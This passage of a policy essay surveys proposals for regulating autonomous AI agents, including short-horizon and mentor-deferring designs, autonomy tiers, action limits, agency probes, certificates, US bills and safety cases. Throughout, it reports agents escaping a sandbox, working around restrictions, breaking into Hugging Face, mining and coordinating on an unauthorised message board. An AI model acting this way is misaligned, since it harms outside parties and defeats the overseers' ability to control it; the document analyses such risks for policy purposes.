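One of Cohen's designs, which is older than the *Science* article, gives the agent a short horizon. A reinforcement learning agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. When the person presses the button to leave, the reward period ends before the door opens. The agent may be able to predict how its advice will affect the world outside, but those effects can't increase its reward. Cohen thinks people could build this, though it would be inconvenient for a business that needs its software to deal with the outside world all day.

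In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose instead building a system that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. Researchers could use it to design experiments. If companies build agents anyway, developers could also use it to estimate the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and block the risky ones.

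In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also worry more about imitation than Cohen did in the interview. They warn that a system trained only to imitate people could still surpass people, because many copies of it could run at once and exchange information very quickly. Each copy might write no better than a person, but a hundred thousand of them working together for a year could do things that no person could. This is a good reason to doubt that regulators should exempt every imitator regardless of how many copies someone runs.

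*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a theoretical agent that plans over a long horizon but avoids anything new. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that some unfamiliar action might bring a very large negative reward, −*L*. Suppose its usual work earns 0.9, and it considers a scheme with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of disaster. If the agent believed a disaster would earn 0, the scheme would be worth 0.99 on average and the agent would try it. If it believes a disaster would earn −100, the scheme is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the agent keeps to its usual work.

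When even the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted AI system. It also hands over control at random moments, less and less often, to learn from the mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that the agent's own planning never causes the first event of any kind that a sufficiently short program could recognise. Only a mentor can cause such an event for the first time, so the agent's safety depends on its mentors.

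This kind of theory could justify an exception to the ban, but it is far from a product. The agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised planner that no computer can run exactly. Learning from mentors would also be slow. Counting only the random handovers on the schedule used in the proof, an agent that values each step 1% less than the one before would still be under a mentor's control about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 4% of the time after a trillion.

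In March 2026 Cohen argued in a talk that AI companies may be heading toward the problem he had described. In the abstract, *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), he lists pessimism, human imitation and short horizons as possible solutions, and says that all of them seem to make a system less capable. A company that adopted one voluntarily would be competing against rivals that had not, so he thinks the solutions will need international coordination.

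## Proposals that regulate by degree of autonomy

Cohen's ban would apply to agents based on how they plan and the resources used to build them. In 2025 several writers proposed regulating systems instead by how much they can do without a person's involvement. Two agents built on the same model could then be subject to different requirements if one asks for approval before each step and the other runs overnight unsupervised.

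### Tiers that combine autonomy with generality and intelligence

Aguirre does not treat autonomy alone as a reason for strict control. His scheme asks whether a system is strong in each of three properties:

- Autonomy: the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions with real effects, without much human oversight. It also counts as strong if it "can easily be made to" do so. Driverless cars and trading bots qualify, and GPT-4 does not.
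- Generality: the system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- Intelligence: the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, and GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties determines the tier, except that the top tier also depends on computation.

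| Tier | Systems | Duty before training | Duty before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Approved safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level, plus independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get a national authority's approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus features such as an off-switch that nobody can remove |
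| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

The authority in the developer's own country handles the duties that apply before training. The developer needs approval to release a model at RT-2 from the authorities wherever people can use it, so a company that offers its agent in 40 countries might need 40 approvals.

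Suppose a company builds the night-time email agent on o3. Aguirre lists o3 as strong in intelligence, and it is presumably also strong in generality, since it can discuss almost any subject. That puts o3 in at least RT-2, so OpenAI would have had to register it before training. Once the company adds a scaffold that lets it deal with suppliers unsupervised, the system is strong in all three properties and belongs in RT-3. But RT-3 requires approval before training, and OpenAI had finished training o3 before the company wrote the scaffold.

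Aguirre's phrase about what a system "can easily be made to" do is meant for such cases. If adding the scaffold is easy, o3 was already strong in autonomy, and OpenAI would have needed approval from the start. Yet he classes GPT-4 as weak in autonomy, even though developers could attach it to a similar scaffold. This is presumably because GPT-4 was not good enough to finish long tasks, so his test of autonomy is partly a test of competence. As general models improve, nearly all will become easy to turn into agents, and few language models that match human experts will be in RT-2.

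Aguirre acknowledges much of this. He writes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests limiting a model's ability to plan, or building systems that avoid questions about what to do.

The same three properties would determine who pays for harm. A developer whose system is strong in all three would face strict liability, under which it must pay even if it took reasonable care. The developer could return to ordinary liability by getting a safety case approved, such as one showing that the system is "passive", meaning that it could do little on its own even after modest modification. Aguirre thinks legislators could introduce strict liability sooner than a full licensing system, because courts already hold developers responsible for damage.

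A robot vacuum cleaner that starts by itself would fall into RT-1 at most, so its maker would have no requirements to meet before building it. Self-initiation raises a system's tier only if the system can also do something complicated once it has started.

### A limit on consecutive actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes measuring an agent's autonomy in actions instead of hours. He reasons that a regulator cannot observe everything that might make an action dangerous, but an agent can record its own actions. Developers can exclude any action that is dangerous in itself. The remaining danger comes from long sequences of actions that each look harmless. OpenAI observed this in July 2026, when its model worked around a restriction.

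In its simplest form, his rule says that an agent may take *T* actions in a row if there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry a very low risk. The agent must then stop or consult a person. The developer, or the organisation deploying the agent, would submit three things:

1. The action space, which is a list of everything the agent may do by itself.
2. The autonomy limit, which is the longest sequence it may carry out before a person intervenes, with an explanation of how the developer counts actions.
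3. Evidence that shorter sequences are safe, such as test results and records of past use.

A regulator would review these documents and decide whether to allow deployment.

Suppose a shopkeeper's agent can read messages, check the stock, email suppliers on a fixed list and place orders of up to $200. Osogami would let the developer exclude actions with negligible outside effects, so only emails and orders count. The developer has records of many harmless runs of up to nine such actions and asks for a limit of ten. One night the agent sends six emails and places four orders. It has spent at most $800 and must now wait for the shopkeeper.

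The agent can spend at most 10 actions × $200 = $2,000 before a person intervenes. A timer that wakes the agent every half hour does not reset the count, because only human intervention does. If the timer did reset it, the agent could take 480 counted actions a day and spend up to $96,000.

This gives the shopkeeper a clear guarantee about money but a weaker one about emails. Each email can contain any text, so developers can't test every sequence of nine emails. They have to test a sample, which can miss rare failures.

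Programming agents present a bigger problem because their list of actions typically includes running a command on a computer, which can do almost anything. Osogami says that an agent is not ready for deployment if its action space is too open-ended for anyone to ensure that the individual actions are safe. A regulator who applied this strictly would have to refuse Codex and OpenClaw. A more lenient regulator could not rely on counting actions, because a single action, such as uploading a malicious package to PyPI, can cause harm.

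The rule would also be slow to adapt. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. An agent that began with a limit of ten actions would need 290 one-action extensions to reach 300, which would take about 24 years if the evidence for each took a month to collect. A regulator could allow larger increases, but experience with ten actions is weaker evidence of how an agent will behave over a hundred than over eleven. Osogami intends his rule to slow the growth of autonomy, and he offers the one-action version as a baseline for further research.

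Osogami extends the limit to groups of agents by counting their joint actions. If agents were counted separately, 1,200 agents with a limit of ten actions each could take 12,000 actions. A central controller could keep the total, or the agents could report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that begin to cooperate by chance. OpenAI's agents came close to doing so on their unauthorised message board.

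### Measuring agency inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to measure agency from the numbers a language model computes while it works. They divide agency into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks, whatever each task requires.
- Independent operation: how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification.
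- Goal persistence: how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that computes a score from these numbers by multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. For goal persistence, the method would work roughly as follows:

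1. Researchers collect tasks with many steps, including some in which a model keeps trying after an obstacle and some in which it gives up.
2. They record the model's activations during each task.
3. They find the weights that best separate the two groups. The resulting probe can then score new activations for persistence.
4. They train another probe to find a direction in which changing the activations changes the model's behaviour.
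5. While the model is running, software adds some amount of this direction to the activations until the score reaches a chosen target.

In symbols, the score is *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. The adjustment is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is the direction and *α* is how far to move along it. Suppose a tiny model has only two activations, *h* = (0.4, 0.6), and the probe has weights (0.5, 1) and no constant. The score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the target is 0.2 and the direction is (0, 1), the software sets *α* to −0.6. The activations become (0.4, 0), and the score falls to 0.2.

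Boddy and Joseph call these controls "agency sliders". They take the idea from Chen and colleagues, who used linear probes to find and adjust a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph have not tested the method on agency, and they say it still needs empirical validation. It is unknown whether a model represents persistence along a single direction, or whether reducing it would leave other abilities intact.

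If the method worked, regulators could require companies to test high-risk agents before release and show that the agents stay within a set level of agency. Regulators could set lower limits for sensitive fields, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores. To address risks to society as a whole, Boddy and Joseph want a ban on developing or deploying any agent above a fixed level of agency.

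A probe might also detect tendencies that a model's answers conceal, which would help with models that recognise tests. It could also take readings during every run after release. But a regulator would need access to the model's internals, and anyone running a downloadable model on their own computer could remove the sliders.

It is also unclear where regulators should set the limits. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and little independence, but high persistence so that it is reliable. OpenAI's long-running model kept trying until it got out of its sandbox, which shows how this combination can be dangerous if the limit on independence fails.

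### Certificates and registers

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. They suggest that an outside body should check that decision and issue an "autonomy certificate", a digital document giving the highest of their five levels of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The certificate applies to a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. An outside body would run its own private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. This body could be a government institute such as AISI, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

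Feng and colleagues explain how to get a certificate but not who should be required to have one. A government could require one before release, or leave it to customers to demand one.

They also admit that researchers lack a good way to measure autonomy. They suggest giving the agent a set of tasks to complete without help. If it reaches a pass mark, it is at level 5, where the user only observes. If it fails, the testers repeat the tasks with more and more help, beginning with simple approvals and later adding advice, until it passes. The help it needed determines its level.

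This test might not distinguish restraint from incompetence. A clumsy agent that never asks permission would fail the first round and might receive a lower level than a competent agent that also never asks, even though the clumsy agent may be more dangerous.

The levels cover only supervision after a request, so a certificate would not show whether an agent can start itself.

*AI Agents* (2025), from the US-based Center for AI Policy, proposes a simpler trigger. Companies would register agents with "advanced capabilities", such as handling money, controlling devices and running code, before releasing them. The federal registration, called an "Autonomy Passport", would record what the agent can do, where it may operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency.

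In addition to registration, the plan would require highly capable agents to operate within digital guardrails that allow only actions approved in advance. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could quickly suspend an agent that caused problems. A qualified professional would have to approve any action that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure. A doctor, for example, would review an agent's proposed treatment before the agent could order it.

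Despite its name, the passport depends on what an agent can do, not how independently it acts. An agent that can run code would need one even if it asked its user before every command. The emergency contact would probably not have helped Shambaugh, because the center's plan applies to companies that release agents, and an anonymous individual ran the agent that attacked him.

By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills with similar elements, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, which resembles the outside checks that Feng and colleagues want. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write standards for using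 agents securely. Organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of the agents' actions. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies seeking federal contracts to meet them. Axios noted that other AI bills had made little progress in that session.

### Autonomy added after approval

All of these schemes have difficulty with an agent that changes after an authority has approved or registered it. Suppose a company gets approval for an assistant that searches the web when asked and checks with its user before doing anything else. A user then connects it to an email account, sets a timer like OpenClaw's heartbeat, and turns off the requests for permission. The model is the same, but the assistant can now contact strangers unprompted and without anyone's knowledge.

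In an article on trustworthy agents, Anthropic says an agent's behaviour depends on four layers: the model, the scaffold, the tools and the environment. A badly configured scaffold or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model. Approving the model alone therefore covers only one of the four layers.

Users can also give a system more autonomy without adding anything to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks permission before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

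The longest periods of work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot fully explain the rise, and suggests that experienced users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. A regulator who checked only new models would have missed the part of the increase that better models did not cause.

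Aguirre would judge a system by the most autonomous version that someone could easily make from it, and he wants regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrails they can from widely available models. This protects the public against later changes, but it holds developers responsible for changes that strangers might make. It also gives developers less reason to make a system ask for permission, because a restriction that users can switch off does not lower its tier.

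Feng and colleagues would require a new certificate whenever the tools or surroundings change, with a faster procedure for small updates. That works for a company with a few products but would be hard to apply to hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations, where any user can add a tool in an afternoon. Osogami's scheme has the same weakness, because a new tool enlarges the action space and makes the original submission outdated. His autonomy limit handles a timer better than a new tool, as long as the software that counts actions keeps working and the user doesn't remove it.

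Boddy and Joseph's sliders would not detect a timer, because a model could have the same activations whether "check the inbox" comes from a timer or a person. The sliders might still restrain what the agent does after the timer starts it.

The inventory in the Stop Rogue AI Act is better suited to tracking changes because the organisation using the agent would update the inventory continuously. If an employee connected an agent to the payment system, the next update should show it. But the inventory depends on the organisation knowing what its employees have installed, and it would not cover a hobbyist at home.

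An authority could also require agents to keep asking for permission no matter how their users configure them. Anthropic argues against any rule that a person must approve every action. It found that experienced users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. It interprets this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in fewer restrictions, but the case of MJ Rathbun, an agent whose operator paid little attention to its questions, supports part of its argument.

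### The case against building fully autonomous agents

If developers and regulators cannot keep a highly autonomous agent within limits, they could decide not to build one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues for this. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in 2026.

They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". It is at the top of their scale of five levels, which describes how much control people give up:

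1. A simple processor produces text that has no effect on what the program does next.
2. A router chooses between paths that a person has written.
3. A system that calls tools chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
4. A multi-step agent decides which of the available functions to use, when to use them and whether to continue.
5. A fully autonomous agent creates new functions and runs them, so people no longer determine what it can do.

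Mitchell and colleagues then examined how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, safety and privacy. They found that some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, but many grow as people give up control. For example, language models make mistakes that look correct. When a system only produces text, a person may notice such a mistake, but an agent may choose the wrong tool because of it and base further steps on the result. If an outsider tricks an agent into revealing confidential information, criminals can use that information to steal money or find more victims.

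Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, such as saving time and helping people with disabilities. They argue that semi-autonomous agents can provide many of these benefits with less risk, because people keep some control. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code might override human control.

Feng and colleagues see two possible exceptions. Human involvement might make the result worse in some very complicated tasks. Developers might also be justified in building a fully autonomous agent for a closed environment where it cannot affect the outside world. The events of July 2026 weaken the second exception, because OpenAI believed its test environment was closed.

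The main difficulty with Mitchell and colleagues' proposal is that the boundary of its top level is unclear. Codex, ROME and OpenClaw agents all write and run code. If that is enough to place them in the top level, companies were already selling fully autonomous agents on a large scale by 2026, and the proposal would require them to withdraw products that many programmers use every day. If "beyond predefined constraints" exempts an agent in a sandbox, ROME would have been exempt until it opened a connection to an outside computer, and its developers would have learned that they had built a forbidden system only after it had acted.

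### Whether autonomy is too vague for law

Critics can use that boundary problem against any law that depends on degrees of autonomy. Consider a programming agent that writes and runs code but asks its user before every command. The proposals would classify it very differently:

| Proposal | Treatment of the agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous, unless its constraints exempt it | It writes and runs new code |
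| Feng and colleagues | Low autonomy | The user decides before each action |
| Aguirre | Strong autonomy, if it is competent | Someone could easily stop it from asking |
| Osogami | A sequence of one action | A person intervenes every time |
| Center for AI Policy | Must register | It can run code |

A company could reasonably claim that this agent is barely autonomous, and a regulator could reasonably disagree. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what the levels of autonomy should be. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief written with the Ada Lovelace Institute, says that developing realistic tests of an agent's autonomy is still an open research problem. Such tests would have to cover the agent's abilities, its tools and how people interact with it.

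Autonomy can also be a poor guide to danger. Anthropic had Claude rate nearly a million actions by agents from 1 to 10 for both autonomy and risk. Routine checks of a computer system's health during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A law based on autonomy alone would therefore regulate the health checks more strictly than the chemical handling. The ratings are one model's judgements, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

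Defenders of these proposals can reply that compute thresholds, though precise, have problems too. Osogami points out that the usual figures are arbitrary, and a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have missed ROME. Defenders can also reply that courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care".

British law already regulates vehicles according to their autonomy. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for how it drives while it is driving itself, and a vehicle needs authorisation before it can drive itself on British roads. Interface wants to allocate responsibility for AI agents similarly, so that developers bear more of it as users lose control. It leaves open whether the most autonomous agents should need authorisation in high-risk settings.

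A court can determine whether a car's driver could steer, accelerate and brake, but Interface notes that nobody has identified equivalent controls for someone using an AI agent. It also found little evidence of how well the British law works, because self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads in April 2025.

Vague categories of autonomy are less of a problem for liability than for pre-approval. A court deciding who should pay for damage can examine what the user could have controlled when it happened. But a developer who needs permission before training has to know which category the system will be in, when it may not yet have a scaffold, tools or users.

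The more definite a proposal's trigger for regulation is, the less it has to do with autonomy. The Center for AI Policy's examples would be fairly easy to write into law, because an inspector can check whether an agent is able to handle money, control devices or run code. But they would cover a large share of useful agents, including those that ask their users for approval before every step.

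## Pre-approval proposals in the United States and what a developer would have to show

Lawmakers can avoid defining autonomy by basing rules on the amount of computation used to train a system. In September 2025, U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would apply to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how autonomously the system acts. A company could not release such a system without taking part in a government testing programme.

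### What the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require

The Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would work as follows:

1. The developer takes part in the programme. Whenever the Secretary of Energy requests it, the developer hands over the system's code, training data and adjustable numbers, along with details of how it trained the system.
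2. Government testers measure how likely the system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control, deception of the people in charge and threats to critical infrastructure. They try to defeat its safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would.
3. The developer receives a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identified.
4. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including certification and licensing requirements. The Secretary updates this plan every year, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

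A developer that refused to take part, or released a covered system without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The bill bars developers from releasing an agent if they have not taken part in the testing, but it sets no pass mark and gives the Secretary no explicit power to refuse release. If the tests found that an agent attacked outside companies in 30% of runs, its developer could still lawfully release it the day after reading the report. The bill is therefore more a compulsory testing law than a pre-approval law. It could become stricter in practice, because it does not define "participate", and a Secretary might argue that a developer has not participated until the testers have finished. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, describes the duty to supply information and the fines as already amounting to "a de facto regulatory scheme".

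The bill defines "deploy" as giving someone access to a system outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a covered agent on its own computers for months before the bar on release applied. The duty to take part seems to start earlier, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer. But it defines a covered system as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, and no system qualifies until its training has passed that figure. A court might have to decide whether a company halfway through a run has any duties.

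The definition would exclude smaller agents. ROME, for example, probably used less than a hundredth of the threshold amount before its reinforcement learning. The Secretary could propose a different definition, perhaps one based on what a system can do, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

### How the bill treats loss of control

The bill lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". A system is in one if it:

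- acts against its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators set
- changes its own rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond the scope that people intended
- pursues goals different from those people intended
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

Only the last item in the definition mentions harm, so an agent that writes 300 words when its user asked for 200 is technically in a loss-of-control scenario, as is one that breaks into another company's systems. This breadth matters little while the programme only collects data. But if Congress later turned the definition into a licensing standard, probably no agent could meet it.

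The list covers unrequested actions thoroughly. ROME's mining and the attack on Hugging Face would each qualify under several of its items. The list does not include self-initiation. An agent that starts at seven every morning because its designer set a timer is doing what its designer intended, so starting that way would not qualify. Self-chosen goals count only if they differ from what people intended, so the list may not cover a system whose developer told it to choose its own goals.

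The bill also defines AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this definition would exclude a machine that had set all its own objectives, though such a machine would presumably worry the bill's supporters most. A court could probably avoid that result, because people give every existing system at least a general purpose.

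The bill's definition of superintelligence requires both independence and competence. A system must be able to work autonomously for long periods, match people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could get round human control. The programme would have to help Congress judge whether such a system was likely and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

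### Forerunners and prospects

In July 2023, a Senate subcommittee led by Hawley and Blumenthal heard testimony from Stuart Russell, who later co-wrote the *Science* article with Cohen. Russell recommended an off-switch that would have to activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself, and he wanted the government to take systems off the market if they broke the rules. His off-switch depends on what a system has already done, so it would have applied to OpenAI's agents only once they had begun breaking in.

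In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that was closer to true licensing. It also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it covered a model only if it was also broadly capable or intended for work in fields such as bioengineering or cybersecurity. Developers would notify a federal body before training and obtain a licence before release. The four senators focused on people using AI for biological, chemical, nuclear or computer attacks. Hawley and Blumenthal added the possibility that a system could do harm without anyone misusing it.

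Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later they were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued in a letter that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". By early December 2026 Congress had still not agreed on the main elements of an AI safety law, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 unless it passes first.

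The November elections made some kind of law more likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would leave the Democrats 11 votes short in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House. The veto matters because President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

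### Newer bills and the burden of proof

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest of the new bills in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already available. Afterwards companies would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval before releasing a model, as Scripps News explains in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Regulators would have full access to the companies' systems, staff and facilities.

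The pause lasts until the department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. An administration that wanted development to resume would therefore have a strong reason to fill the posts quickly, and also a reason to write undemanding rules.

The permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to interpret. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Depending on what counts as a broad range, the ban might cover commercial models that already write software, solve mathematical problems and draft contracts. Casar said that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but a company's lawyers would want a written definition of which systems are banned.

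Other proposals leave companies free to release a model unless the government can justify stopping them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Senate negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

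Anthropic has offered lawmakers a narrower draft, which CNA describes in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under this draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

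| Proposal | Who has to show what | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | The developer shows that it has taken part in testing | The bar on release does not |
| Sanders and Casar | The developer satisfies rules that a new department has yet to write | Yes, during the pause on training and modification |
| FRONTIER Act | The government finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
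| Anthropic's draft | The government convinces a judge of an imminent risk above a fixed size | Apparently yes, through the court |

Only Sanders and Casar's bill would make a developer wait for approval, and it does not specify what evidence the developer would need to obtain it. When there is doubt about a model, their bill favours withholding it, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft favour releasing it.

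Hawley has also proposed a liability law, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he wrote with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. It would make developers liable for hacking by their agents if they knew or had reason to know that the agents could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A court would judge what the agent had done, so nobody would need to predict its behaviour in advance. But a fine or a prison sentence cannot undo a very large disaster, and the threat of punishment would do little to deter an operator as hard to identify as MJ Rathbun's.

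### What a safety case contains

A developer that did need approval could argue for it in a safety case. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, explains how to build one for an advanced AI system. The developer first describes the whole setup in which the system will operate, including its users and surrounding software. It lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and its assumptions about how people will use the system. Then it divides the setup into parts, argues that each part is safe enough, and checks whether the parts could cause harm together.

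Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types:

- Inability: the system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if it tried.
- Control: the system might be able to cause the outcome on its own, but outside measures such as monitoring and restricted access prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the outcome despite those measures, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
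- Deference: an AI adviser judges the system to be safe, and the developer has good reason to trust the adviser.

As systems become more capable, developers lose the use of these arguments roughly in that order. The developer of a robot vacuum cleaner needs only the first, because the machine is unable to do things like empty a bank account. An agent that can write and run code is able to cause many kinds of harm, so its developer has to rely on controls. If the agent might defeat those controls, the developer has to show that it would behave safely without them.

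### A safety case for the night-time email agent

Suppose a company wants to offer its email agent to 1,000 shops. The agent runs every half hour, reads messages from suppliers, answers them and places orders. The company's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1% chance of causing any shop or outsider a loss of more than $10,000 during the next year. The company assumes that shopkeepers cannot add tools and that each checks the agent's orders once a week.

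| Supporting claim | Type of argument | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot break into other computers | Inability | It fails easy hacking tasks, even after specialists train it to do its best | A better model would need new tests |
| It cannot spend more than $1,000 a day | Control | The payment service refuses any order above $200 and any sixth order in a day | The limits must run on a computer the agent cannot change |
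| Its emails do not cause serious losses | Trustworthiness | It handles 30,000 simulated wake-ups without a serious mistake | Weakest step: the test is far too small, and real suppliers may behave differently |

The argument about money is fairly strong because it doesn't require anyone to know why the agent misbehaves. The agent can waste at most $7,000 before the weekly check, whether it misunderstands an order, falls for a fraudulent supplier or pursues some purpose of its own.

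The argument about emails fails because the payment limit has no effect on what the agent writes. One message could commit a shop to buying $50,000 of stock or make a false accusation that ruins a supplier. The agent will wake about 17.5 million times a year (48 × 365 × 1,000). Thirty thousand clean tests show, with 95% confidence, only that serious mistakes occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 wake-ups, so there could still be up to about 1,750 a year. To show by testing alone that the expected number per year is below one, the company would need about 53 million clean simulated wake-ups, and the simulation would have to match real use.

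A regulator should reject this safety case, but the company could fix it. It could let the agent send only fixed replies by itself, such as a confirmation that a delivery has arrived, and hold everything else until the shopkeeper approves it. The case would then rest on a stronger argument about control instead of a weak one about the agent's behaviour, though the agent would do less at night. For many self-initiating agents, the easiest way to strengthen a safety case is to limit what they can do without approval, even though that freedom is what made them attractive.

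Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also consider a risk case, the best argument that the system is dangerous. A critic of the email agent would probably start with the $50,000 email. Clymer and colleagues also want regulators to keep reviewing a safety case after approval and withdraw consent if new evidence undermines it. Continued review matters for an agent that might wake 17.5 million times a year, because its first week of use would produce about 11 times as many wake-ups as the whole test.

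### Where the gate should stand

An authority can require a company to get approval before it trains a system, uses it internally, or releases it. Most of the evidence in a safety case exists only late in this sequence, but an agent can do harm much earlier.

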